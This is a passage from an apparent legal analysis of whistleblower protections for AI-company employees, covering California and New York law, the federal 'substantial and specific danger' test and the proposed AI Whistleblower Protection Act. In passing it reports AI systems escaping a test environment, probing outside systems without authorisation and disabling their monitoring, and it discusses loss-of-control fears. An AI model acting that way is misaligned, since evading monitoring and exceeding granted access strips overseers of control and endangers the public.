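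The section protects information that "discloses a violation", and a prediction fits those words less well. Kim has the same difficulty, since his lawyers say he warned that xAI's neglect "virtually guaranteed" unlawful acts. The section also protects an employee who refuses to take part in an activity that "would result in" a violation, but that part doesn't mention reasonable belief. An executive who refuses to approve a launch may therefore have to show that it would have broken the law, even though the violation she was trying to prevent would have been her evidence.

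Her concern about teenagers could have fallen under consumer law. If OpenAI had launched the feature with a promise that only verified adults could use it, and she reasonably believed that the verification didn't work, she could have reported the promise as misleading. Before the launch, there may have been no such promise to report, so the section is least likely to protect an early warning, which would have been the most useful to OpenAI.

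In October 2026, three more former OpenAI employees said that the company had fired them for being outspoken about safety. OpenAI says that they mishandled sensitive information (Huo, 2026, *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*) and called this a "breach of trust" (CBS News, 2026, *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"*). If that information included trade secrets, the exception in section 1102.5 could defeat their claims even if their concerns were about violations of law. Their claims might fail even without the exception if their concerns were only about safety.

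### Leaving these harms to existing law

For these harms, what an employee can report depends on what legislatures have already prohibited, and only loosely on how serious the harm is. An employee in California can report that her company's chatbot overcharges subscribers by a dollar a month in breach of consumer law. But if she believes the chatbot makes lonely people dependent on it and that some of them will come to serious harm, she can report this only if she first identifies a law that prohibits it.

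One can reasonably argue that a new AI whistleblower law should still leave these harms out. Discrimination law has its own agencies, courts and decades of precedent, and a second definition of discrimination for AI would invite disputes over which one applied. A government office set up to handle secret evidence about biological weapons has no special skill in judging whether a lender discriminated. Section 1102.5 would also cover violations of any law that California later passes on chatbots. A narrow AI law could then concentrate on dangers that existing law misses. The EU, by contrast, addresses both fundamental rights and large-scale AI risks in one act.

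This argument is convincing for unlawful discrimination, at least in California. But it depends on existing law covering the near-term harms, and often the law covers only those that are already illegal. LawAI points out that New York's law can protect a warning about serious harm to a single person. In California, SB 53 lets some employees warn about lawful dangers, but only those that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over a billion dollars in damage.

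This leaves a gap between illegal conduct and catastrophic risk. If an employee in California has good reason to think that a lawful chatbot feature will lead to the deaths of ten users, section 1102.5 doesn't cover her because the feature is legal, and SB 53 doesn't cover her because ten deaths fall below its threshold. A drafter could close that gap without changing discrimination law, by protecting warnings of death or serious injury below the catastrophic threshold. Misinformation would be much harder to add, since a judge would have to decide which lawful falsehoods were dangerous enough to report.

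## "Substantial and specific danger": the US test for lawful but dangerous conduct

An employee who has good reason to think that a lawful chatbot feature will kill ten users is better protected in New York than in California. In New York, she doesn't have to identify a law that the feature breaks, because the state also protects reports of a "substantial and specific danger" to public health or safety. The same phrase has been in the federal Whistleblower Protection Act, which covers government employees, for decades, and the proposed AI Whistleblower Protection Act would apply it to AI companies. Its meaning comes mostly from disputes between federal agencies and their staff.

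The federal Act protects an employee who discloses what she reasonably believes is evidence of lawbreaking, abuse of authority, gross mismanagement, gross waste of public money, or a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. Any one of these is enough, so the danger does not have to be unlawful.

### The Park Police chief

Teresa Chambers ran the US Park Police, who patrol federal parks, parkways and monuments in and around Washington. In 2003 the White House budget office decided not to seek more money for her force. She told a Washington Post reporter and a congressional staffer that she had too few officers and that this put the public at risk. Her employer, the Department of the Interior, placed her on leave that December and dismissed her in July 2004.

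The Merit Systems Protection Board, which hears federal employees' appeals, ruled that Chambers had only disagreed with a policy about which reasonable people could differ. In *Chambers v. Department of the Interior* (2008), the Federal Circuit, which reviews the board's decisions, rejected that reasoning. It held that the board had used the test for gross mismanagement, whereas the Act treats dangers separately. The court understood why the board had made this mistake, since every police budget trades one risk against another and almost any decision about it endangers somebody. But an employee who objects to a policy may also be disclosing a danger that results from it. The current statute, as quoted in *Turner v. Good*, has a similar express rule, which protects criticism of a lawful policy decision only if the employee reasonably believes that the criticism reveals something like a violation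 of law or a substantial and specific danger. This matters for AI because releasing a model is usually a lawful business decision, and a company can describe almost any warning about it as a disagreement over strategy.

The court named three factors for deciding whether a danger is substantial and specific: the likelihood of the harm, its timing, and its nature, meaning its potential consequences. A danger that could cause harm only under "speculative or improbable conditions" should not qualify. A harm expected in the immediate or near future counts for much more than one expected in the distant future. According to the court, likelihood and timing affect how specific the danger is, and the consequences affect how substantial it is. The court gave no numbers for any of the factors.

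Two years later, in *Chambers v. Department of the Interior* (2010), the Federal Circuit applied the factors to Chambers's statements. She had told the reporter that traffic accidents had increased on the Baltimore-Washington Parkway, where two officers now often patrolled instead of the recommended four. The court held that this disclosure was protected because traffic accidents are a serious danger, Chambers had identified the cause, and the harm had already happened, so it was certain. Her belief was also reasonable. The test is whether a "disinterested observer" with the essential facts she knew or could readily have found out could reasonably reach the same conclusion. Her expertise in public safety and her supervisor's admission that staffing could affect traffic safety both supported her case.

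Chambers's remark that she had asked for $8 million more for the following year was not protected. She argued that it was part of a larger warning about the danger of having too little money and too few officers, but the court thought a budget figure alone revealed no danger. An AI researcher who disclosed only that her company had halved its spending on safety would probably lose for the same reason. She would have to describe what had gone wrong, or was about to go wrong, as a result.

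In January 2011 the board ordered the department to reinstate Chambers with back pay, according to JURIST's *Employee protection board orders reinstatement of US Park Police chief* (2011). She had made the protected remark to a newspaper, so government employees have had some protection for public disclosure for years, although Ganz and Koch regard such protection as unprecedented in the United States.

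### Warnings that come too early or say too little

In a 1978 report that the Federal Circuit quotes, a Senate committee illustrated the difference between a general worry and a specific danger. The law would protect an engineer at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission who alleges that a reactor's cooling system is inadequate, but not an employee of the Environmental Protection Agency who complains that the agency isn't doing enough to protect the environment. The engineer has to know which part is faulty, but she doesn't have to predict when the reactor will overheat.

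The board drew on this example in *Sazinski v. Department of Housing and Urban Development* (1997) and stated that the Act does not protect revealing a "negligible, remote, or ill-defined peril" that involves no particular person, place or thing. In *Herman v. Department of Justice* (1999), the Federal Circuit held that the Act also does not protect disclosing a danger "only potentially arising in the future". Taken literally, *Herman* would exclude nearly every warning, because people usually warn about things that haven't happened yet.

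Other decisions don't go that far. When the Federal Circuit reviewed past cases in 2010, it found that successful employees had shown either past harm or "detailed circumstances giving rise to a likelihood of impending harm". One was a body-armour designer who warned the army that real anti-personnel mines were much more powerful than the threat he had been told to design against. The board protected his complaint. Another worked for an agency that transports nuclear weapons, and objected to a proposal to put people without suitable education or experience in charge of safety. The change had not yet happened, but her detailed account of the risks was enough for the board to hear her case, though not necessarily for her to win it.

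These two cases are the most encouraging for people who test AI models. The designer complained, in effect, that a product had passed the wrong test, and people often make the same complaint about AI safety evaluations.

### New York's section 740

New York Labor Law section 740 applies to private employers and was much narrower until 2022. The earlier text, reproduced in Bond, Schoeneck & King's *Old Labor Law Section 740*, protected an employee who reported a violation of law only if the violation "creates and presents" a substantial and specific danger, so the employee needed both illegality and danger. A separate provision covered health care fraud. In *Quirk v. Emergency Housing Group, Inc* (2003), the New York Appellate Division upheld the dismissal of a claim because the plaintiff had not established an actual violation that created such a danger. Even a reasonable belief that there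 was one would not have been enough.

The amended text, set out in the New York State Senate's *Retaliatory action by employers; prohibition*, separates the two requirements with "or", so an employee can now be protected for reporting a danger even if the conduct is lawful. It covers an employee who discloses an "activity, policy or practice of the employer" that she reasonably believes either breaks a law, rule or regulation, or poses a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety.

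The law covers former employees and independent contractors, and it applies even if finding problems is part of someone's job. It also protects an employee who objects to or refuses to take part in "any such" practice. Because of that wording, the reasonable-belief standard seems to apply to refusals too, so an executive who refused to approve a dangerous launch would not have to show that the launch would have broken the law, whereas in California she might have to.

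An employee may report to a supervisor or a public body, which includes legislatures, agencies, courts and the police but not the press. Before going to a public body, she must normally try in good faith to notify a supervisor and allow a reasonable time to fix the problem. She can skip this step if the danger is "imminent and serious", if the practice could reasonably be expected to endanger a child's welfare, or if she reasonably believes that her supervisor already knows and won't act. A danger can therefore be specific enough for protection but not imminent enough to justify going straight to a public body. In many AI disputes this distinction won't matter, because the supervisor will have read the test results and decided to release the model anyway.

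The word "public" may exclude dangers to a single person. A 1995 note by the law firm Kauff McGuire & Margolis, *New York Appellate Courts Rule on "Whistleblower" Law*, describes the old section as covering threats to the public but not to a single individual. LawAI reads New York's law as able to protect a warning about serious harm to one person. That reading is plausible for a chatbot with many users, since a flaw that leads one of them to suicide may do the same to others, but it is less plausible for a danger that arises only from one person's unusual circumstances.

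New York's judges have given little guidance on how the amended wording applies to lawful dangers. A New York State trial court quoted the new text in *Cueto v. Jura Pentium Inc* (2025), but the employer argued that the plaintiff could not have reasonably believed the company had broken a law. State judges don't have to follow the Federal Circuit when they interpret a state statute, although they may well find *Chambers* persuasive. Applying the *Chambers* factors to a New York employee therefore partly means predicting what those judges would decide.

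### The Attorney General's appeal to AI workers

On 17 September 2026 New York's Attorney General, Letitia James, asked AI workers for information about conduct in the development of AI products, including conduct that might break state or federal law. Her alert named no company but cited cybersecurity, economic and other safety risks, according to *New York urges AI workers to report unsafe or illegal development practices* (2026), a local news report. Workers could report through her office's whistleblower portal, anonymously if they wished.

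The alert's exact wording matters to someone deciding whether to respond. Legal 500's *NYAG's New ASSET Unit Signals Increasing AI-Related Enforcement Activity From States* (2026) quotes a request for information about "dangerous and potentially illegal activity". Gurrieri's *NY AG Seeks Tips From Workers On AI Firms' Unsafe Activity* (2026) describes it as covering dangerous *or* potentially unlawful conduct. The "and" wording would exclude a danger that is plainly lawful, while "or" would match section 740 more closely. James probably didn't intend to turn away a worker with evidence of a lawful but catastrophic danger, and the worker's legal protection depends on the statute, not on the alert's wording.

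The invitation is broader than the statute in one respect, because it mentions economic risks. A worker who takes that at face value might report that her company's product will put thousands of clerks out of work. Unemployment is not ordinarily a danger to public health or safety under the statute, and causing it is usually lawful, so section 740 would probably not stop her employer from dismissing her. Mondaq warns companies that acting against any employee who complains carries significant legal risk. That is sensible advice for a company, but it does not guarantee that the employee is protected.

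Most of the laws that James's office says it may enforce address violations rather than lawful dangers. They include New York's SHIELD Act, which requires reasonable data security, and the federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which covers hacking. From January 2027 they will also include the RAISE Act, which requires large developers to disclose their safety measures and report incidents. Her office may therefore receive a protected warning about a lawful danger and have no obvious law to enforce. It could still investigate whether the company had misled customers, or pass the warning on. In November James announced a new AI enforcement unit, which Crowell & Moring expects to supply technical expertise to the rest of the office (*New York Attorney General Establishes First-of-its-Kind AI Enforcement Unit*, 2026).

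### A pathogen and a prediction

Suppose a biologist at an AI company in New York tests a model due for release next week. She finds that it gives usable help with producing a dangerous pathogen once a user has bypassed its safeguards. Her manager decides to release it anyway, and she writes to the state health department.

The nature of the harm is the easiest factor for her to show, since an epidemic could kill a great many people. Timing is fairly easy too, because the danger begins when the public can use the model next week. The company will object that an attack might come years later or never, but the reactor engineer in the Senate's example also didn't know when the cooling would fail.

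Likelihood is harder to show. Someone has to want to cause an epidemic, get past the safeguards, obtain the materials and succeed in the laboratory, and the company will call this chain of events speculative. The biologist can reply that a small risk from each user adds up. If one user in a million would try and could succeed, a model with a million users has about a 63 per cent chance of having at least one such user. But nobody knows whether the right figure is one in a million or one in a billion, and with the smaller figure the chance falls to about 0.1 per cent. The body-armour case helps her a little, because the designer did not have to show that any particular soldier would step on a mine, though mines are common in war and biological attacks are rare.

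Her belief also has to be reasonable. Her training as a biologist supports it, much as Chambers's experience did. Her case would be weaker if a colleague had already shown that the model's instructions don't work and she could easily have found this out. Otherwise, she has a good claim, because she can identify the model, the method of bypassing its safeguards, the answers it gave and the release date. A judge would probably see her report as closer to the reactor than to the general complaint about the environment.

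Suppose that one of her colleagues believes that AI systems built in the next twenty years will escape human control and kill everyone. He tells a state agency that the company should stop building more capable models. The harm could hardly be more substantial, but he can't say which system will cause it or when. Much of the next twenty years falls in the distant future that the Federal Circuit told judges to discount. If he says 2028 instead, the date is near enough, but it depends on a forecast of technical progress rather than on anything he has seen at work. Section 740 also requires him to point to a practice of *his employer*, and his fear may be about the whole industry.

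Experts also disagree about the probability of losing control. That doesn't defeat his claim by itself, because the question is whether a disinterested observer *could* reasonably share his belief, and a minority view can be reasonable. But if he puts the probability at 10 per cent, he is reporting a harm that he thinks probably won't happen, while the Federal Circuit looked for harm that was likely in the "reasonably foreseeable future". The biologist might put the chance of an attack even lower, but she can describe the circumstances that would make one possible, which he can't yet do for a system that doesn't exist.

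He could strengthen his case by making a narrower claim. Suppose the current model has switched off its monitoring in several tests, the company will connect it to company servers next month, and the number of people reviewing its actions has fallen from four to two. If he reports those facts, his warning closely resembles Chambers's remark about the parkway. The resemblance is closer still if the model's unauthorised actions have already increased. He may still worry mainly about extinction, but he doesn't have to prove it is likely if a smaller, nearer harm would be serious enough.

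Reporting a substantial and specific danger is easier after an incident. Before an OpenAI model reached Hugging Face's systems, an employee who warned that one might break out of its test environment would have had to argue about how likely that was. An employee who now reports that the same weakness remains can point to what happened, and may also have a violation to report. After an AI security breach at OpenAI, a group of state attorneys general asserted that the company might have broken consumer protection and data privacy laws, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. They also asked OpenAI to ensure that employees did not suffer retaliation.

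### A low bar for severity and a high one for specificity

Sayidali and colleagues argue that the standard is neither new nor unusually broad, and that courts have not required a catastrophe. The decisions support the second claim. Traffic accidents were enough in Chambers's case. In a case about violent patients, the Merit Systems Protection Board found the prospect of bodily injury to hospital staff substantial. In *Aquino v. Department of Homeland Security*, an administrative judge protected a warning about removing the posts that control queues at a screening checkpoint. These dangers are far less severe than California's catastrophic threshold requires.

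The standard's long history is less reassuring to someone deciding whether to speak. Between 2004 and 2011, the Federal Circuit considered Chambers's remarks twice and the board considered them several times. In 2009, one of the two board members hearing the case thought that two of the three remarks in the main charge were protected, and the other thought that none were. The court then settled the dispute by ruling only on the remark about traffic accidents. If it can be this hard to decide whether a police chief's comments on staffing are protected, an AI employee's lawyer will often have to tell her that she can't be sure hers would be.

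The more serious problem is that the test is strict about specificity. The Federal Circuit treated likelihood and timing as part of whether a danger is specific, and consequences as part of whether it is substantial. On a strict reading, terrible consequences can't make up for a low probability. A 1 in 1,000 chance of killing a million people has an expected toll of 1,000 deaths, far more than would be expected from a shortage of officers on a parkway, but a judge could dismiss the danger as improbable without considering the toll. The court described its factors as guides, so a judge could also accept a lower probability when more lives are at stake. The nuclear transport case gives some support for this, since accidents with nuclear weapons are rare, but the court emphasised how detailed the employee's allegations were, not how many people an accident might kill.

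As a result, the standard poorly fits the three risks named in the 2024 letter. Entrenched inequality does not ordinarily endanger health or safety, and misinformation does so only in cases such as false medical advice. Loss of control can qualify, but usually only if someone connects it to a particular system and a fairly near date.

There is good reason to require particular facts, because an employee who repeats a general prediction of extinction gives a regulator nothing to inspect, and people outside AI companies publish such predictions all the time. This is a weaker reason to require that the harm be near. An engineer might find a definite flaw in how her company trains its models and expect it to become dangerous only when the models are much more capable. A regulator could inspect that flaw today, and the company could probably fix it more cheaply now than later. Under *Herman* and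 *Chambers*, though, the fact that the harm is years away would count against her.

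## The AI Whistleblower Protection Act: violations, unanswered dangers and security lapses

In May 2025 Senator Chuck Grassley, an Iowa Republican, and five colleagues from both parties introduced a bill that would bring the phrase "substantial and specific danger" to private employers across the United States. The *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (U.S. Congress, 2025), numbered S. 1792, would forbid an employer to retaliate against a current or former employee or contractor for reporting any of three things:

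1. a violation of federal law connected with AI;
2. a failure to respond appropriately to a substantial and specific danger;
3. a lapse in security that could let someone acquire an advanced AI system.

The bill calls both violations and unanswered dangers "AI violations", and it calls a security lapse an "AI security vulnerability". An employee needs only a reasonable belief that the conduct she reports fits one of the definitions.

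### Violations of federal law

The bill covers any violation of federal law "related to or committed during" the development, deployment or use of AI. "Committed during" is odd because it describes when a violation happened, not how it relates to AI. If a company breaks federal wage law by underpaying the workers who label its training data, an employee could report it because the violation happened during the development of AI. Read literally, the bill would also cover a bank that launders money while its staff happen to be using a chatbot. A judge would probably want a closer connection to AI. But judges also try not to treat any part of a statute as redundant, and "committed during" adds nothing if the violation has to be related to AI.

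The bill covers the bank because it defines an employer as almost anyone in commerce who pays people to work. Its text doesn't limit protection to people who work for AI companies, although Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026) describes it that way. A nurse whose hospital uses a diagnostic model would have the same rights as an engineer at OpenAI.

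Unlawful discrimination fits this category well. An engineer at a company that makes a general-purpose model has a weak claim under Title VII if a customer builds a discriminatory hiring tool on it. S. 1792 refers to "any violation" and does not limit this to the employer's, so she could report the customer's. Federal law also forbids discrimination in lending, housing and much of health care, so the bill could cover reports about a biased mortgage model or a tool that misses tumours in darker skin. The engineer would still have to reasonably believe that the discrimination was unlawful, and the dispute over disparate impact makes that harder.

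A breach of state law is not an AI violation under the federal bill, which matters because Congress has passed few laws aimed at AI and the states have passed many. In September 2026, California enacted Adam's Law, which requires companies that run companion chatbots to maintain crisis protocols and parental controls (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). If an employee in California reported that her company had no crisis protocol, section 1102.5 of the state's Labor Code would cover her report. A colleague in Texas would have to argue that the missing protocol also broke federal law or left a serious danger unaddressed.

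New federal duties would automatically widen the category of violations. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) describes the FRONTIER Act, a House bill that would require developers of the most powerful models to report safety incidents. If Congress passed it, an employee could report a developer that failed to report an incident.

The bill sets no minimum severity for violations of law. Legal 500 gives the example of "AI washing", in which a company exaggerates its use of AI, and notes that two investment advisers have settled SEC charges over it. An employee who reported such a fraud would probably be protected even though it put nobody in physical danger.

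### Failures to respond

The bill's danger provision protects employees who report a "failure to appropriately respond" to a substantial and specific danger. This is narrower than the description by Sayidali and colleagues, who say the bill protects reports of such a danger whether or not anyone has broken a law. New York's section 740 and the federal Whistleblower Protection Act do protect reports of the danger itself.

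The difference depends on timing. Take the biologist who finds that her company's model gives usable help with producing a pathogen.

| Situation when she reports | Has anyone failed to respond? |
|---|---|
| She has just found the problem and nobody else knows | Not yet, unless the company should have found it sooner |
| Her manager has delayed the release while a team works on a fix | Probably not |
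| Her manager has promised a fix but kept the release date | Arguably, if the fix is unlikely to be ready |
| Her manager has read the results and released the model unchanged | Yes, on most readings |

The most troubling case is the first warning about a danger, which is the one the company most needs to hear. Suppose an employee tells her manager what she has found and he fires her the same afternoon. Taken literally, this part of the bill doesn't protect her, because nobody had yet had a chance to respond to the danger when she spoke.

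A judge could avoid that result. The bill protects "information regarding" an AI violation, and her report was arguably information regarding the failure that followed it. Dismissing the person who found the danger is also a poor response to it. But the bill forbids retaliation *because of* a protected act, and it is awkward to say she was reporting a failure that hadn't happened yet. Congress could solve the problem by protecting reports of both the danger and the failure.

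For the same reason, an employee usually couldn't take a danger to a regulator while the company was still dealing with it properly. This makes some sense, because AI developers test their models to find dangers, and a regulator would learn little from a separate letter about each one that a company was about to fix. But an employee who suspects her company of stalling has to judge when a slow response has become a failure, and she loses her protection if a court finds her judgement unreasonable.

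The bill doesn't define "appropriately" either. A company could argue that an internal review like the one in OpenAI's 2026 policy is an appropriate response, even if the company then releases the model. An employee would say that only a response that reduces the danger is appropriate. The text doesn't settle the point, but the employee's reading seems better, because otherwise a company could respond to any warning just by discussing it.

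The reasonable-belief standard helps an employee who has no way of knowing that another team is quietly fixing the flaw, because her belief that nobody is doing anything may well be reasonable. Companies would therefore have a reason to tell their staff what they are doing about known dangers.

Two events at OpenAI in September 2026 show the difference between a failure and a response. Lau and colleagues cite a New York Times report that executives dismissed employees' warnings about weak oversight of model testing to keep releases on schedule. If the report is accurate, those employees had evidence that OpenAI had failed to respond, and possibly evidence of a specific danger. Days before the report, OpenAI had paused training of its most capable models after its agents probed outside systems without authorisation. An employee who told Congress about the same weaknesses during the pause would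 have had to explain why the pause wasn't enough.

To qualify, a danger must be to public safety, public health or national security, so only some misinformation counts. False advice about vaccines can endanger public health, and a foreign government's propaganda campaign might endanger national security if the employee can identify the campaign. A chatbot that misleads people about tax policy endangers neither. The Act doesn't cover entrenched inequality or unemployment unless someone has broken a federal law.

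Harm to users is easier to report under the bill, because it sets no minimum number of deaths. An employee who expects a lawful chatbot feature to kill ten people could report it once the company had refused to act. Legal 500 cites chatbots that encourage users' delusions as a reason to pass the bill.

The bill's coverage of loss of control depends largely on whether courts read "substantial and specific danger" as the Federal Circuit did for government employees, emphasizing harm that is likely and fairly near. The bill refers to a danger that AI "may pose", which might cover less certain harms, though a judge could find that "specific" already excludes speculative ones. Unlike section 740, the bill doesn't require employees to point to a practice of their own employer, so a researcher worried about the whole industry faces one less obstacle but must still describe a specific danger.

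### Which AI systems count

The bill gives five alternative definitions of artificial intelligence. One covers systems that learn from experience and improve when exposed to data, and another covers systems that solve tasks requiring "human-like perception, cognition, planning, learning, communication, or physical action". The bill sets no threshold of computing power, so it covers a small firm's fraud detector as well as a frontier model. This breadth helps it cover discrimination, because a fairly simple hiring model can reject thousands of people.

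Most of these definitions rely on the term "artificial system", which excludes any "common commercial product" with AI embedded in it, such as a word processor or navigation software. Congress used nearly the same exclusion in the Advancing American AI Act of 2022, which concerns how federal agencies use AI. There it kept agencies from having to treat every copy of a word processor as an AI system, but in a whistleblower law it could stop an employee from reporting a danger.

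ChatGPT is common and commercial, so a company might argue that the bill's exclusion covers it. The argument is weak because the exclusion is for AI embedded in another product, and ChatGPT is itself the product. An AI assistant inside a word processor is a harder case. If an engineer finds that the assistant will give users instructions for making a nerve agent, her employer can point out that the bill excludes word processors by name.

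She could answer that one of the five definitions, "a set of techniques, including machine learning", doesn't use the term "artificial system", so the exclusion doesn't apply to it. The machine learning inside the word processor would still be artificial intelligence even if the word processor isn't an artificial system. A judge might suspect that this defeats the purpose of the exclusion, but the exclusion would still limit the security category, which covers only artificial systems. Deleting the exclusion would be simpler, since an employee would have nothing to report about a word processor that poses no serious danger and breaks no law.

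### Security lapses

The Act defines an AI security vulnerability as a failure or lapse in security that "could potentially allow" someone to acquire emerging AI technology "by theft or other means". The employee doesn't need to show that anyone has stolen anything, that a theft is likely or that it would hurt the public. An engineer who discovers that a former contractor can still download her company's best model could report this even if the contractor is honest and has never tried to download it.

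This is a much lower threshold than the bill sets for other dangers. One justification is that a thief can remove a stolen model's safeguards, and the developer cannot get the model back. But the definition does not distinguish theft by a hostile government from theft by a commercial rival, so it also protects a warning about a theft that would harm only the company's shareholders.

The category is narrow in other ways. It covers only systems whose performance, complexity or autonomy is at least comparable to the state of the art at the time of the lapse, so an older model that is still good at finding weaknesses in hospital networks might fall outside it. It also covers only the *acquisition* of a system, so a lapse that only lets a saboteur secretly alter a model, or a hacker read customers' conversations, doesn't count. When an OpenAI model broke out of its test environment and reached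 Hugging Face's systems, the problem was what the model could get into. An employee who foresaw the escape would have had to report it as an unanswered danger, unless the same weakness could also have let someone obtain the model.

Leopold Aschenbrenner's dismissal from OpenAI shows how the category might work. Aschenbrenner was a researcher on the company's superalignment team, which studied how to control AI systems much more capable than people. In a June 2024 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he said he had written an internal memo calling the company's security "egregiously insufficient" to stop foreign actors from stealing its models or its main technical secrets. After a security incident, he shared the memo with some members of the board. He said human resources gave him a formal warning for doing so.

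OpenAI fired him in April 2024 over an alleged leak. He said the supposed leak was a brainstorming document about safety that he had sent to three outside researchers after removing anything sensitive. He also said the company told him that the memo was a major reason it fired him instead of warning him again. OpenAI told the New York Times in July 2024 that the concerns he had raised did not lead to his departure, and that it disagreed with his description of its security.

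S. 1792 would cover at least part of Aschenbrenner's memo. He would not have needed to show that OpenAI had broken a law or that a theft would endanger the public. The bill's definition clearly covers his warning about stolen models. It covers his warning about technical secrets less clearly, because it defines emerging AI technology as an "artificial system", and a method for training a model isn't a system. The New York Times reported that a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging in early 2023 and took details of its technology from staff discussions, but did not reach the systems where the company built and stored its models. An employee who reported only that lapse would have to argue that it could also have led to the theft of a model.

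Under the bill, he would have had a strong claim if OpenAI dismissed him for the memo, but none if it dismissed him for sending a document to outsiders, because the bill doesn't protect disclosures to outside researchers. The bill's rules of proof, borrowed from federal aviation law, favour the employee in such disputes. He would have had to show only that the memo contributed to the decision, and OpenAI would then have needed clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed him anyway.

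### Who may receive a report

An employee may report to the Attorney General, a regulatory or law enforcement agency, or any member or committee of Congress. Inside the company, she may report to someone with supervisory authority over her, or to a colleague she reasonably believes can investigate or address the problem. She doesn't have to report internally first.

The bill doesn't mention boards of directors, although the 2024 letter listed the board first among its proposed recipients. A court would probably treat directors as having supervisory authority over everyone in the company. But an employer could object that an outside director neither supervises the employee nor works for the company, and Aschenbrenner's case suggests that this is worth settling in the bill's text.

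State agencies seem to qualify, because the bill refers to "a regulatory or law enforcement agency" without the word "federal". If so, an employee would have federal protection if she told California's attorney general that her company had broken federal law, but not if she told the same office that it had broken California law, unless her report also revealed an unanswered danger or a security lapse.

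The AI Whistleblower Protection Act would not protect disclosures to the public or the press. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, announced on X that he was leaving Anthropic. He wrote that the two companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives", as Lau and colleagues report. The bill covers former employees, but it wouldn't protect a post on X, whatever it said. A senator would have been an eligible recipient, but the same warning would still have been too general because it identifies no particular system or flaw.

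The bill also protects a report only if making it is a "lawful act", so an employee who reports a danger that breaks no law could lose protection. The Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 gives immunity to a person who reveals a trade secret in confidence to a government official, but only if she does so solely to report a suspected violation of law. S. 1792 counts a failure to respond to a danger as an "AI violation" but doesn't make it illegal. A company could therefore argue that an employee who gave a regulator confidential test results had no immunity, and that her disclosure wasn't lawful. A confidentiality agreement alone wouldn't defeat her claim, because the bill prevents contracts from waiving its protections. But that provision applies only to contracts, not to trade secret law. A sentence extending the immunity to every report the bill covers would remove the doubt.

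### Is the bill too broad?

In June 2025, 22 organisations wrote in support of the bill to Senator Bill Cassidy, who chairs the committee responsible for it. According to Senator Grassley's office, they argued that employees, more than regulators, have been among the first to warn about new technologies, often about conduct that was "dangerous but not yet illegal". Grassley has argued that whistleblowers help Congress keep up with a fast-moving industry, in a statement released by Senator Coons's office (2025). In 2024, Stephen Kohn thought that existing state exceptions should protect warnings of catastrophe, but he also called the bill a "turning point" in a statement reproduced by Capitol Releases. He had good reason to support the bill as well, since an express right is more useful to an employee than a prediction about what a state court will decide.

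These arguments support protecting reports of lawful dangers, but they don't justify covering every federal violation committed while someone was using AI. An employee with an ordinary wage complaint could present it as an AI violation to get the bill's remedies, which include double back pay. Employers with no connection to AI development could reasonably object to that. Deleting "or committed during" would answer their objection without affecting any warning about AI.

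Companies could also object that words like "appropriately" and "could potentially" make it unclear which reports the law protects. This objection is weaker, because an employer that treats a doubtful report as protected gives up the freedom to punish the person who made it, which is a small loss when the report stays confidential.

The risk of leaking secrets is a stronger objection. To limit that risk, LawAI proposed sending broad reports to a government office equipped to handle them. S. 1792 lets an employee go to any member of Congress, and the Constitution protects members from being sued for what they say in debate. A member could therefore make public a warning that explained how to bypass a model's safeguards. Still, a rule that let employees report only to the executive branch would be little use to someone whose complaint was that the executive branch had ignored the danger.

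Sayidali and colleagues think the bill doesn't go far enough in some respects. It protects only people the company pays, so it leaves out academics and other outsiders who test models unpaid, even though companies rely on outsiders to find some of the dangers in their models. If a company cut off such a tester's access after an unwelcome finding, the bill would give her no legal claim.

### The bill in Congress

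The bill has made little formal progress. In May 2026, the legislation tracker BillTrack50 listed seven sponsors but had recorded no action since the Senate referred the bill to committee a year earlier. LegiPlex's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* lists a House bill, H.R. 3460, as the same measure. According to Legal 500, its co-sponsors include Jay Obernolte, a California Republican who wrote much of the House's proposed AI legislation.

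In June 2026 Grassley and Chris Coons, a Democrat from Delaware, proposed the protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. Sayidali and colleagues call the amendment "nearly identical" to S. 1792. They say it adds coverage for contractors and stronger remedies, but S. 1792 already covers independent contractors and provides for reinstatement and double back pay. By their description, the amendment keeps the same test for which dangers employees may report.

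Grassley also tried to pass S. 1792 in late September by unanimous consent, which a single senator can block. Legal 500 doesn't name an objector, and the bill was still pending in November. Lau and colleagues report that Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills in September, but that doesn't show who stopped this one, which has three Republican sponsors in the Senate.

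*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the contents of the final defence bill were still unsettled on 1 December 2026, when lawmakers were pressing to add restrictions on chip exports. The amendment's inclusion was therefore unconfirmed. Bills that Congress hasn't passed expire when its term ends in early January, so if the amendment fails, the sponsors will probably have to start again in a Congress where Democrats control both chambers.

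## California's catastrophic-risk threshold and the laws and bills that follow it

California already protects some warnings about AI dangers that break no law, while the AI Whistleblower Protection Act is still pending in Congress. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 29 September 2025, applies to frontier developers, companies that train AI models using more than 10^26 computing operations. It requires them to publish safety information and report certain incidents to the state, and it bars them from punishing employees for certain reports, including some about catastrophic risk.

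Few companies train models this large. In January 2026 LawAI counted two publicly known frontier developers, OpenAI and xAI. The San Francisco Public Press describes Anthropic as subject to the law too. An employee may not know whether her employer qualifies, because companies seldom publish how much computing power they use.

### Who may report what

Any employee of a frontier developer may report a violation of SB 53, but only a *covered employee* may report a danger that breaks no law.

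Section 1102.5 of the Labor Code gives employees a general right to report violations. SB 53 imposed new duties on developers, so their employees can now report breaches of those duties too. The Legislature expressly preserved the right of employees outside the covered group to report violations of the Act. For example, an accountant at OpenAI who learned that the company had hidden a reportable incident from the state could tell any government agency.

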